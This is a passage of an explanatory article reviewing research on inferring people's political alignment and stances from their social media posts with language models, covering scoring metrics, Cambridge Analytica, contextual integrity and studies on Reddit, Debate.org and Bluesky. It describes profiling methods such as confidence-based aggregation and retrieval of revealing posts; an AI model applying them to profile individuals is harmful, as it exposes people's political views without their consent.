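# Inferring people's attitudes from their posting histories with language models, and the privacy risks

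## How many ordinary posts can reveal an attitude

Political inference from posting histories means estimating a person's politics from what they have written online. A posting history is all the posts and comments by one account that an observer can read. Most of a typical history has nothing to do with politics and covers subjects such as cars, bad knees and last night's match. But tastes and phrasing correlate with party, so even a history that never declares an allegiance carries some evidence about its author's politics. Researchers and political consultants have drawn such inferences with statistical tools for more than a decade, and more recently they have turned to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

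### Remarks, stances and attitudes

An attitude is a person's lasting evaluation of a party, policy, group or idea. A remark is a single utterance, which may be made out of irony, bad temper or a wish to please others. A stance is a position for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a candidate or a proposed law. Political alignment is broader and means the party or political side closest to a person's views. Someone aligned with the Democrats can oppose a particular Democratic policy, so correctly guessing a person's party doesn't reveal many of their individual stances.

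Stance is easy to confuse with mood. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a tweet that supports Hillary Clinton while expressing sadness that she lost the presidential race. The survey also compares stance and mood in SemEval, a public test set from 2016 in which annotators labelled 4,063 tweets by stance towards five targets. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% had a positive tone while 63% opposed atheism, presumably because many spoke warmly of God. Software that measured only mood would classify most of these tweets as supporting atheism.

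A single tweet can also mislead about its author's settled view. In *Your Stance is Exposed!*, an earlier study from the University of Edinburgh, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) looked at the 167 people who had more than one tweet in the same test set. Nineteen of them had tweeted both for and against a single target, although one side clearly dominated (16 tweets to 1, for instance). This is why text-level inference, a judgement from one text, differs from user-level inference, a judgement about the person from many. Combining the evidence from many texts into that one judgement is called aggregation.

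Researchers also distinguish stance detection from stance prediction. Detection means inferring a person's stance from posts that discuss the target, such as their view of Donald Trump from posts about him. Prediction means inferring it from posts that don't discuss the target, such as posts about fishing, or guessing how the person will react to a future event. Prediction can be used even on people who have deliberately kept quiet about a subject. It is also harder to check, because someone who has never stated a view has left nothing to compare the guess with.

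### Scoring the guesses

Older systems learned to predict an author's party from thousands of texts labelled with their authors' parties, by finding which words were associated with each party. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives a language model an instruction and a text but no labelled examples, and the model relies on its general training to answer.

To score either kind of system, an experimenter needs reference labels, which the experiment treats as the true answers. These may come from the party users declare on their profiles, from a survey, or from the forums users visit. Each is only a proxy for the attitude. A profile may be out of date, and some people visit a partisan forum to argue with its members. The attitudes of people who declare their party may also be easier to infer than those of people who don't, in which case the score overstates the method's accuracy for everyone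 else.

Suppose an experiment has 100 accounts, and a model's answers come out like this:

| Reference label | Model answers "Republican" | Model answers "Democrat" |
|---|---|---|
| Republican (40 accounts) | 24 | 16 |
| Democrat (60 accounts) | 6 | 54 |

The model answered "Republican" 30 times and was right 24 times. Its precision for Republicans, the share of its positive answers that are right, is therefore 80%. It found 24 of the 40 Republicans, so its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

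$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.69$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This mean is closer to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by labeling only the most obvious Republicans or by labeling everyone Republican. The same calculation for Democrats gives 0.83. Macro F1, the unweighted average over the classes, is 0.76.

Macro F1 is useful when one class is much larger than the other. If 90 of the 100 accounts belonged to Democrats, a program that always answered "Democrat" would be right 90% of the time but would get a macro F1 of only about 0.47, because it scores zero on the Republicans. With two equal classes, random guessing gets about 0.5, which is the baseline for judging results on party.

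Precision also depends on how common the group is. If the model from the table were run on 1,000 accounts of which only 40 were Republican, it would still find 24 of them. But it would also still mislabel one Democrat in ten, producing 96 false alarms and lowering precision from 80% to 20%. Anyone who uses such a tool to search a large population for a rare opinion will mostly find people who do not hold it.

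### Why weak clues add up

One comment about a pickup truck is a poor guide to anybody's vote. Suppose that a model, given a single text, picks the right one of two parties 62% of the time. Now give it eleven texts by the same person, let it judge each one separately, and take the majority. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that at least six of the eleven judgements are right is

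$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.62^{k}\,0.38^{\,11-k}\approx 0.80$$

So eleven guesses, each barely better than a coin toss, combine into one that is right four times in five. With three texts, the combined guess would be right 68% of the time, and with 51, about 96%. Wrong guesses tend to cancel out while the slight lean towards the truth accumulates, so a set of posts can reveal an attitude even if no single post does.

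The weak point is the assumption that the clues are independent. Some Democrats hunt, live in the country and write about both all the time. A model that associates hunting with Republicans will misread such a person's first comment about hunting and the next ten for the same reason, so the eleven comments are closer to one clue than to eleven.

A variation on the example shows how much this lowers accuracy. Suppose the model reads each text correctly 70% of the time for 80 people in 100, but only 30% of the time for the other 20, who have some misleading habit. Text-level accuracy across everyone is still 62%, but a majority vote over eleven texts is now right for about 75% of people instead of 80%. Even with thousands of texts per person, the vote only approaches 80%, because each extra text makes the wrong answer more certain for the 20 people with the misleading habit. If the errors were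 independent, accuracy would approach 100%.

In practice, the gain from pooling a person's posts varies a good deal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, found that pooling each person's non-political texts raised a model's macro F1 by 0.193 on Reddit but by only 0.066 on the debating site Debate.org. Errors shared across a person's texts may not explain all of that gap, since the Reddit users also had more texts each.

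### From Facebook Likes to voter files

The idea that many trivial clues can together reveal something about a person is older than language models. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, meaning the pages and other things they had endorsed with a click. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They reduced the columns to 100 underlying patterns and fitted a regression that predicted each trait from a person's mix of patterns. They then tested the predictions on people whose answers had not been used to fit the regression.

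The model's reported area under the curve (AUC) for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans was 85%. This means that, given one Democrat and one Republican chosen at random, the model ranks them in the right order 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It does not mean that the model labelled 85% of people correctly. The result is still strong, given the limited information available to the model. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay, for example, had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model had to rely on popular and only slightly informative Likes such as Britney Spears. Fans of Hello Kitty were more likely to hold Democratic views. Accuracy rose with the number of Likes, but each additional Like improved it less.

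Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tried to turn this kind of research into a product. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the firm and its parent group worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge psychologist whose Facebook app could still collect data about its users' friends. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people answered survey questions about their personality, political orientation and voting habits, and let the app collect their Likes. Kogan used this data to train an algorithm that predicted personality from Likes alone, so it could also score friends who had not taken the survey. The app collected data on 50 to 65 million of those friends. The firm and its parent spent more than $500,000 on the app and the analysis.

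Users were told that the app would not download their names or anything else that identified them, but it collected their Facebook IDs. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the FTC's complaint. The FTC found that the company had deceived users and ordered it to delete the data and everything derived from it.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office examined the servers and laptops it had seized from the firm and reported to Parliament in a closing letter, ICO (2020). It found records on about 30 million US voters, with scores that included whether each was likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. The tools were mostly free, standard software. The models had some success on the people in their training data, but their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower", and the firm's own staff had doubts about management's public claims. Investigators could not establish which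 of the Facebook data, if any, a specific campaign had used. The affair is good evidence that a company could score a large part of an electorate without its knowledge, but not that the scores were accurate.

### Views that nobody posted

Likes at least record something a person endorsed. In the Edinburgh study, Aldayel and Magdy tested whether a person's online connections reveal attitudes just as well. They took the SemEval tweets and collected three kinds of network data for each author whose account still existed. The first was the accounts and websites the author interacted with, the second was the accounts and websites in tweets the author liked, and the third was the accounts the author followed or was followed by. They trained the same simple classifier on each kind of data and on the text of the tweet.

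Text alone gave an F-score of 69.8 out of 100. Interactions, likes and followed accounts each gave a little over 71, and text plus interactions gave 72.49. Some of the most useful signals had no apparent connection to the subject. Interacting with the book site Goodreads helped indicate support for feminism, and retweeting the Telegraph, even about Prince Charles's gardening, was associated with concern about climate change.

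The university announced in the Bayes Centre's *AI & Social Media* that the result shows people's opinions can be predicted even if they never post about them. This is an extrapolation, because everyone in the test data had tweeted about the topic, which is how their tweets came to be included. Likes and follows had a slim advantage over text when the classifier had to choose between "for" and "against". When it could also answer "neither", they did clearly worse than text (at best about 63 for the full set of likes and 62 for followed accounts, against 68.5 for text). The experiment also compared a single tweet with a network drawn from thousands of items.

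Aldayel and Magdy do cite an earlier experiment that used people's interactions to predict their attitude to Muslims after the Paris attacks of 2015. Its reported accuracy was 88% even for people who had never discussed Muslims before. It is therefore plausible that someone's attitude to a topic can be predicted even if they have never discussed it, but the Edinburgh figures are better evidence that networks carry about as much information as a single on-topic tweet.

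### What language models changed

All of these projects needed training data and someone who could build a model from it. Kogan's app had to survey a quarter of a million people before it could predict anything about their friends. A language model doesn't need this step. Lee and colleagues argue that it has already learned links such as the one between taste in cars and political party from the web text it was trained on, so profiling no longer requires a data specialist with a large private dataset. The older systems used Likes or follower lists in a fixed format, while a language model can use the ordinary prose that people leave all over the internet.

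In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) think that privacy researchers have been slow to notice how much can be inferred from ordinary posts. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences by the kind of incident each addressed. About 92% dealt with models that repeat their training data or with leaks of users' own conversations. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring personal attributes, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about a person.

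Guessing a person's attitude no longer requires labelled data, but measuring how often the guesses are right still does. Someone who gives a language model a neighbour's comments gets a fluent answer with no estimate of how often such answers are wrong.

### Public posts and private views

Inference can breach a person's privacy without anyone disclosing a fact he had kept back or told in confidence. Kosinski and colleagues distinguished data that a system has recorded from information that someone can statistically predict from them. If a model concludes from a man's posts about gardening and trains that he votes Labour, nobody has leaked anything, because he published the posts himself and none of them states the conclusion. Keeping secrets is therefore a weak defence, since he cannot know which harmless remark will lead a model to such a conclusion. Kosinski and colleagues also warned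 that even incorrect predictions could endanger a person's freedom or life. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, so the status of a merely inferred opinion has practical consequences.

Compiling a person's posts can raise privacy concerns even though anyone could have read each one. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar issue long before social media, in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists had sought the FBI's "rap sheets", which combine a person's arrests, charges and convictions from police forces across the country. Parts of that information were already public in one place or another, but the Court held that the compiled records could stay closed. According to the Department of Justice's guidance on the ruling, *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, the Court saw a strong privacy interest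 in keeping compiled computerised information from disclosure, and used the term "practical obscurity" for what the compilation would destroy.

Practical obscurity means that scattered facts are fairly safe as long as they are too much trouble to collect. It used to protect ten years of comments spread across forty forums. Each comment was easy to open, but hardly anyone would read them all to find out how a stranger votes. A language model can do that in minutes. The legal precedent for practical obscurity applies only loosely here, because it concerned what a government must release from its own files. It doesn't give anyone a right to stop a private person from reading public posts.

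Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a more general answer to the claim that public information is free for any use. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit* gives a standard illustration. Few people mind if a doctor passes a patient's records to another doctor, but most object if the doctor sells them to a marketing company, although the records are equally sensitive in both cases. Under the theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Someone who comments in a forum for people with diabetes shares information with fellow patients in exchange for advice. If a campaign feeds that comment to a model to estimate the writer's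 political party, the recipient, the type of information and the terms all change, even though the comment was never secret.

The theory is hard to apply, as Mireshghallah and Li concede. An open forum with a million readers has no settled norms about who may read it and for what purpose, and a social scientist, an advertiser and a police officer would each describe the norms differently. Inference adds another difficulty. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that raw data such as bare GPS coordinates seem meaningless, and so escape norms that attach to meaningful kinds of information. Similarly, a remark about a truck becomes political information only when somebody combines it with the same person's other posts.

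## Party alignment inferred from Debate.org and Reddit conversations

Lee and colleagues measured how well language models can infer a person's party alignment by combining posts that are mostly not about politics. They collected posts by people whose party they knew or could reasonably guess, and asked two models which party each person was closer to. On Reddit, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got a macro F1 of 0.606 on individual non-political texts and 0.799 when the researchers pooled its answers for each person. How worrying the higher score is depends a good deal on who these people were and what the researchers counted as non-political.

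### Where the people and their labels came from

On Debate.org, two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. Lee and colleagues used the 3,511 debaters whose profiles identified them as Republicans (1,776) or Democrats (1,735). They treated everything a person wrote in one debate as one text, which gave 22,265 texts from 2007 to 2018. The user who started a debate chose one of 23 categories for it, such as politics, religion or music.

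Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers guessed it from where people commented and how others voted on their comments. In September 2024 they collected the comments under the month's 1,000 most popular posts in each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They dropped anyone whose comments there had a negative average score, meaning more downvotes than upvotes, on the theory that members of a partisan forum upvote their own side. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining people from each forum and labelled them Republicans or Democrats accordingly.

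They then downloaded up to 100 recent comments by each person from across Reddit and removed those from the two forums that had supplied the labels. They combined each person's comments in the same forum into a single text, because most Reddit comments are very short. That left 1,992 people with about 23 texts each. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the Debate.org categories based on their descriptions, and they counted everything outside "Politics" as general conversation.

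### Three ways to combine the answers

For each text, the model returned a party and a confidence score from 1 to 5. It could not answer "neither" or "can't tell". The confidence score was informative, even though the model simply wrote it alongside its answer. GPT-4o's F1 was around 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 on those where it was most confident.

Lee and colleagues tried three rules for combining these answers into one party label for each person. The majority vote picks the party the model names most often. The confidence-weighted average counts each Republican answer as 1 and each Democratic answer as 0, gives more confident answers more weight, and rounds the result. The maximum-confidence rule keeps only the person's texts with the highest confidence score and takes a majority vote among them.

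Suppose a user has written in five forums, and the model answers like this:

| Subject of the text | Party | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Truck repair | Republican | 3 |
| Fishing | Republican | 2 |
| Football | Republican | 1 |
| Nursing | Democratic | 4 |
| Baking | Democratic | 3 |

The majority vote is Republican, by three texts to two. The confidence-weighted average is

$$\frac{3+2+1}{3+2+1+4+3}=\frac{6}{13}\approx 0.46$$

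which rounds down to 0, so this rule gives Democratic. The maximum-confidence rule looks only at the nursing text and also gives Democratic. If the model had given the baking text a confidence of 1 instead of 3, the average would have been 6/11, or about 0.55, and the weighted rule would have switched to Republican. The maximum-confidence rule would still have given Democratic.

On Reddit, the maximum-confidence rule inferred each person's party from an average of 2.4 of their 21 general texts. It was still the best of the three rules in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text.

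### How well it worked

On general Reddit texts, which exclude every forum classed as political, the confidence-weighted average raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.606 to 0.772, and the maximum-confidence rule raised it to 0.799. Under the same maximum-confidence rule, F1 on texts from political forums was 0.829, only 0.03 higher.

The average debater on Debate.org had only about five general texts, and pooling raised F1 on these texts from 0.619 to 0.685. F1 on political texts was 0.750. Some debaters may have argued a side for the exercise, which would cause errors if a model treated their arguments as their own views.

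Lee and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that anyone can run on their own computer, and several conventional classifiers. The classifiers learned from four fifths of the data, and all the systems then had to judge the remaining fifth. The researchers repeated this five times, with a different fifth each time. These are the macro F1 scores on general texts:

| Site and system | Single text | Person, majority vote | Person, maximum confidence |
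|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GPT-4o | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.689 |
| Reddit, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.520 | 0.529 | 0.640 |
| Reddit, best trained classifier | 0.579 | 0.619 | not tested |
| Debate.org, GPT-4o | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.649 |
| Debate.org, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.595 | 0.612 | 0.617 |
| Debate.org, best trained classifier | 0.612 | 0.599 | not tested |

GPT-4o's score for Reddit users is only 0.689 here, well below 0.799, probably because each round tested a fifth of the texts, or about four per person instead of 21. If so, the gap roughly shows how much a longer history raises the score.

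*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) reports a similar effect for a model given only the Reddit forums people used, not what they wrote. Ten forums were too few to tell which side a person was on on economic issues. Accuracy passed 80% at around 80 forums and levelled off soon afterwards.

The table makes GPT-4o's lead over the trained classifiers look larger than it is. Lee and colleagues used only majority votes for the classifiers, saying that these don't report confidence. But two of the classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, produce probabilities that could have been used as confidence scores. When GPT-4o is also limited to a majority vote, its lead is about 0.02 on Reddit and 0.03 on Debate.org. Even a small lead is notable, though, because GPT-4o worked zero-shot.

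### How non-political were the texts?

A text counted as "general" if GPT-4o had not categorized its forum under politics. The most common general forums included r/JordanPeterson and r/Anarcho_Capitalism (under philosophy), r/climateskeptics (science), r/FOXNEWS (news) and r/MarchAgainstNazis (society). The researchers also collected the comments less than two months before a presidential election, when people were probably bringing politics into more conversations than usual.

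Lee and colleagues anticipated this objection. They used half of the users to train a classifier that recognises political writing, then removed whatever it flagged from the general texts of the other half. GPT-4o's pooled F1 on the remaining texts was 0.722, and Llama's was 0.745. These are fairer estimates than 0.799 of what non-political posts reveal. They are still inexact because the Reddit filter was mediocre, with a macro F1 of 0.673 at telling political texts from others. It must have missed some political comments and removed some non-political ones.

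On the filtered texts, the gain from pooling depended on how the predictions were combined. A majority vote raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.578 on single texts to 0.613. If the errors had been independent, a vote over 15 predictions, each right 58% of the time, would have been right almost three times in four. Llama's majority vote scored lower than its single-text predictions (0.502 against 0.528), but its maximum-confidence score was the 0.745 reported above. Most likely, each model tends to give the same default answer when a text contains no evidence of party alignment, and in a majority vote these defaults outnumber the few informed answers.

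Most of the improvement came from finding the two or three texts that revealed a person's party alignment, rather than from adding up many weak clues. A long posting history is risky largely because it is more likely to contain such a text, so someone who keeps politics out of 95 comments in 100 may get little protection from doing so.

### Which subjects reveal most

On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred party alignment almost as well from a person's debates about religion (0.742) as from their debates about politics (0.750). It scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health, and economics was also revealing. Sports, music, fashion and films were much less revealing. The two models largely agreed on which subjects were easy, and their scores had a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. GPT-4o's scores on the two sites were also correlated (0.67), although entertainment was more revealing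 on Reddit. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the Reddit comments are more recent and lifestyle topics have become more political.

They tested two explanations for these differences. The first was that people discuss some subjects in language that resembles political language. To measure this resemblance, they used a program to turn each text into 768 numbers representing its meaning, averaged the numbers for each category, and compared each average with the one for politics. On Debate.org, categories closer to politics tended to have higher F1 scores (a correlation of 0.57).

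Some subjects may also attract the same people as politics. If 60 people write about religion, politics or both, and 20 write about both, the overlap is a third. F1 also rose with this overlap (a correlation of 0.63). Both patterns appeared on Reddit too, though the overlap pattern was weaker there.

The results can't settle which explanation matters more, because there were only 22 categories to compare and the two measures are related, since politically active people use political vocabulary in the categories where they post. The difference matters for privacy. If religion is revealing because of what people say about it, anyone who discusses religion is exposed, but if the reason is that political enthusiasts gather there, someone who never argues about politics may reveal much less than these scores suggest.

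For each word in a category, Lee and colleagues also averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained it. Among texts about cars, "car" had a low average and "Tesla" a high one. In economics, "penny" had a low average and "tax" a high one, and in music, "Taylor Swift" had a high one. GPT-4o was right more often on texts containing words that had high averages.

Democrats used some of these words, such as "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian" (an electric car brand), far more than Republicans did. But both sides used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model was presumably responding to what people said about these subjects, not just to their being mentioned. The analysis can't prove that any given word caused an answer. The researchers did not delete "Tesla" from the comments and rerun the model, so the word's high score may partly reflect the words around it.

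### Whose politics the labels record

The Reddit labels are based on the assumption that people whose comments get upvoted on r/Conservative are Republicans, and that those upvoted on r/democrats are Democrats. To check this, five of the researchers read 50 upvoted comments from the two forums, each with the title of the post it replied to, and guessed the writer's party. Their individual guesses matched the label 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 92% of the time. This shows that the comments sound partisan, but it doesn't confirm how the commenters vote, since nobody asked them.

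People who comment in a party's forum are also an unusual group. *Classification without (Proper) Representation* (Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens, 2022) compared three common ways of identifying partisans on Reddit, using comments from 2005 to 2019. It found 16,451 people who displayed a political tag, or "flair", beside their username, 30,503 who had written something like "I only vote Republican", and 526,875 who took part in partisan forums. A little under half of the people with flair or a written declaration were also active in partisan forums.

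The three methods select different kinds of partisans, and even which side is larger depends on the method. Conservatives were 74% of the people with flair and 65% of those in partisan forums, but only 41% of those who had declared a side in writing. People in the forum group also commented in a narrower range of forums and replied with more hostility.

Accuracy on one group of people didn't carry over well to another. Alkiek and colleagues trained an older type of language model on labelled comments and averaged its predictions over up to 20 comments per person. When trained and tested on people with flair, the model had an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance), but the same model got only 0.55 on people from partisan forums. The best result across all three groups was 0.60.

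In the 2022 study, keeping only the most confident predictions didn't help much either, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it did. GPT-4o is far stronger than the model in the 2022 study, and it read all of a person's comments in a forum together, while the older model scored each comment separately. Either difference could explain the better result. The 2022 study is a good reason not to assume that the newer scores apply to other Reddit users, though it doesn't refute them.

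Self-declared labels can also be unreliable. Alkiek and colleagues found 5,524 accounts whose users had declared themselves both conservative and liberal within 90 days. These accounts were unusually active and controversial, and many probably belonged to provocateurs.

Similar problems had appeared on Twitter years earlier. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) tested methods with reported accuracies above 90% on ordinary users who rarely discussed politics, and accuracy fell to barely 65%. They blamed the gap on how earlier researchers had collected their test users.

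Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the users they studied were more willing than average to signal their party alignment. All of the Reddit users had commented under popular posts in a party's forum, and all of the Debate.org users had listed a party on their profile. The experiment did not test people who had done neither, and they have the most to lose if a model correctly guesses their party.

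### Checks against surveys and voter records

A better test would take its reference labels from a source other than people's public behaviour. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023), which reviews earlier methods, describes one that correctly identified the official party registration of 78% of about 42,000 users. That is lower than many published scores, but the test placed few restrictions on who was included. Another method's accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 97.2% depending on the type of user, and was highest for people who followed politicians.

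Surveys can also capture people who don't fit either party. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) asked 3,938 American Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. About one in ten chose "apathetic" or "other" instead. An experiment like that of Lee and colleagues would either leave these people out or assign them a party they don't support.

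The signal is also weaker for moderates, who are largely absent from a sample of people active in party forums. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found that a group of words such as "god", "pray" and "blessed" distinguished very conservative users from very liberal ones with a correlation of 0.25, but moderate conservatives from moderate liberals with a correlation of only 0.11.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues was also limited to English and to American parties, and a truck or a Taylor Swift album may reveal little about someone's politics in other countries. Kurnaz and Hale (2022), in *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, provide some evidence from Britain. They studied Twitter users who had taken online quizzes that match voters with parties, and labelled them left or right according to whether they matched better with Labour or the Conservatives. They removed every tweet that contained any of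 433 political terms. Their best classifier got an F1 of 0.70 from the remaining tweets, compared with 0.81 from the political ones.

Non-political posts can reveal political leanings outside the United States. However, Kurnaz and Hale had to train their classifiers on labelled users, all of whom had chosen to publish their quiz results.

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) checked inferences by GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, against survey answers from 1,384 people with active accounts on X (formerly Twitter), many of them British. The models were given only each person's username and could look up the account. They had to classify each person as liberal, moderate or conservative. Politics was the hardest of the four traits to infer. GPT-4o was right more than half the time but did significantly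 worse on conservatives, and o3 didn't get above 50%.

These results look much weaker than those from Reddit, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Alizadeh and colleagues counted everyone except the strongly liberal and the strongly conservative as moderate, so the middle group included people who lean towards opposite parties. It is also unclear how much the models read. In a separate trial with invented accounts, the models guessed the politics of suspended accounts, which show only a name and a picture, about as well as those of live accounts.

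Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Lee and colleagues with current models, or with survey answers as labels. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so they could well score above 0.799 on the same users today, though the text still limits what any model can infer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) compared several generations of models on a related task, inferring things about Australian Facebook users from the adverts they saw. The labels came from a questionnaire the users had answered.

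From one browsing session, GPT-5 identified a person's gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. When choosing among five options for party preference, GPT-5 was right 25% of the time and GPT-4o 26%. The test covered only 100 sessions, so small differences mean little, and the models used adverts rather than posts, so the results may not carry over to posts. Combining sessions also helped here. When Chen and colleagues combined all of a person's sessions, Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the party correctly for about 40% of 891 people, but its macro F1 was still only 0.24, compared with 0.20 for random guessing.

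## Stances of 8,467 Bluesky users towards Trump and Harris

Lee and colleagues collected at most 100 comments per Reddit user, so GPT-4o could read everything they had on each person. Many accounts have thousands of posts, which can take a model a long time to read, and the irrelevant ones may mislead it. One solution is retrieval, in which a program that uses less compute searches the history for the few relevant posts and the language model reads only those. Another is to have a model condense the history into a short summary.

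In *POLITISKY24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) used retrieval to estimate how 8,467 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, felt about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, the main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. They published the estimates for each person. Because they searched for posts about the candidates, their task was stance detection, which should be easier than guessing a person's party from comments on unrelated topics such as trucks and baking.

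### From 18 million posts to about seven per question

Rostami and colleagues chose Bluesky partly because its data is open, while X had restricted access. Bluesky users can build public feeds that gather posts on a subject, and the team monitored three feeds about US politics from 12 to 27 November 2024, starting a week after the election. They found 8,561 people with at least ten posts in these feeds and downloaded everything each person had ever posted or reposted on Bluesky, about 18.4 million items. Removing 94 people who had nothing in English left 8,467. The team kept up to 1,000 recent English posts from each person, an average of 336, including reposts but not replies or posts quoting someone else.

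The researchers searched the posts with an embedding model, which turns each text into numbers representing its meaning. They did the same with short statements of support for and opposition to each candidate. For each candidate, they retrieved the five posts whose numbers were closest to those of the statements of support and the five closest to those of the statements of opposition.

That should make ten posts, but the average was a little over seven, most likely because the two searches often returned some of the same posts. If so, the embedding model was better at recognising that a post was about Trump than at telling praise from criticism.

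DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China, then used the selected posts to classify each user's stance as "favor", "against" or "neither". It also gave a reason, the posts and phrases it had relied on, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The labelling rules counted support for a candidate's party in the election as support for the candidate. The labels therefore don't clearly separate stance from political alignment, since a loyal Republican who never mentioned Trump could count as favouring him.

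### How accurate the labels are

Three experts in US politics read the posts of 445 people (446 in the preprint) and labelled their stances. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.74 on Trump and 0.79 on Harris, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek's answers matched their labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 74.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4. DeepSeek's score is probably a little too high, because Rostami and colleagues used the same 445 people to choose the model and to report its accuracy.

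The average also hides a large difference between the candidates. The precision and recall figures below follow from the counts that Rostami and colleagues published:

| Stance | Experts' labels | Model's labels | Labels in common | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Trump | 16 | 29 | 14 | 48% | 88% |
| Against Trump | 390 | 379 | 362 | 96% | 93% |
| Neither (Trump) | 39 | 37 | 16 | 43% | 41% |
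| For Harris | 219 | 199 | 164 | 82% | 75% |
| Against Harris | 50 | 69 | 40 | 58% | 80% |
| Neither (Harris) | 176 | 177 | 127 | 72% | 72% |

On Trump, the model agreed with the experts about 392 of the 445 people, or 88.1%. Always answering "against" would have scored 87.6%, because nearly everyone in the sample opposed him. The model was still better at telling stances apart, with a macro F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.31 for always answering "against". It was less accurate on Harris, at 74.4%, but that result is more impressive because always giving the most common answer would have scored only 49.2%.

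The model labelled 29 people as Trump supporters, and the experts judged only 14 of them to be supporters. It found almost all of the real supporters but mislabelled 15 other people, which is a common problem when searching for a rare opinion.

Rostami and colleagues then ran the model on the other 8,022 people, which produced 16,044 labels, one per person for each candidate. It labelled 6,759 people as against Trump and 345 as for him. If its precision was the same as in the test, about half of those 345 labels are wrong, although 29 test cases are too few for a good estimate. The model's average confidence in the 345 labels was 0.89.

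The most common confusion was between "neither" and "favor". When the experts chose "neither", the model output "favor" 19.2% of the time, typically because a user had shared good news about a candidate or quoted the candidate without comment.

Rostami and colleagues also sorted the model's errors by cause. Faulty reasoning, often about sarcasm, accounted for 32.9%. Another 21.0% occurred because the search had not retrieved good enough posts. In other cases, the model missed an explicit statement in the posts it was given, or failed to interpret a blue heart emoji next to a wave emoji as a reference to a Democratic "blue wave".

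In a further 24.6% of the errors, more than one reading was reasonable. One user planned to vote for Harris despite hating her, and thought her government would be easier to deal with than Trump's. The model labelled this as support and the experts labelled it "neither". Both answers are defensible because people can vote for a candidate they dislike. Nobody asked the users themselves, so the 81% measures how often the model agreed with the three experts.

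### What the selection can distort

All of these people were unusually interested in politics, having posted in political feeds at least ten times in 16 days. Rostami and colleagues also chose the 445 test users by the hashtags they had used, some of which openly declared a side. They acknowledge that such people may hold clearer or more extreme views than others. Bluesky also leans left, so the test includes only 16 Trump supporters, and it is hard to say how well the method would work on a site with many.

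The labels have no dates. The posts go back to November 2022, though far more come from November 2024 than from any other month. A user who turned against Harris after her defeat still gets a single label for the whole period.

The choice of posts affects the result as much as the choice of people. Suppose one woman criticised Harris 200 times over two years and endorsed her five times in the week of the election, while another did the reverse. If the search works perfectly, it gives the model five posts for Harris and five against in both cases, and these don't show which stance was typical. A vote over all of each woman's posts would have kept the proportions.

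A search also returns the closest posts it can find, even if none of them is close. For someone with no opinion of Harris, the "most favourable" posts may be cheerful news items, which could explain some of the confusion between "neither" and "favor". Leaving out replies removes many of the arguments in which people state their views most directly. Reposts made up 30.5% of everything downloaded, and a person may repost someone else's words without agreeing with them.

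Even so, retrieval makes long histories riskier for the people who wrote them, because a search program can pick out the few revealing texts that Lee and colleagues found important.

### Summaries of past posts

Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, gave models a written summary of the person posting instead of a selection of posts. They used a collection from the discussion forum politics.com that co-author Tony Mullen and Robert Malouf had assembled by 2006. It includes 257 people who had described themselves as on the left or the right.

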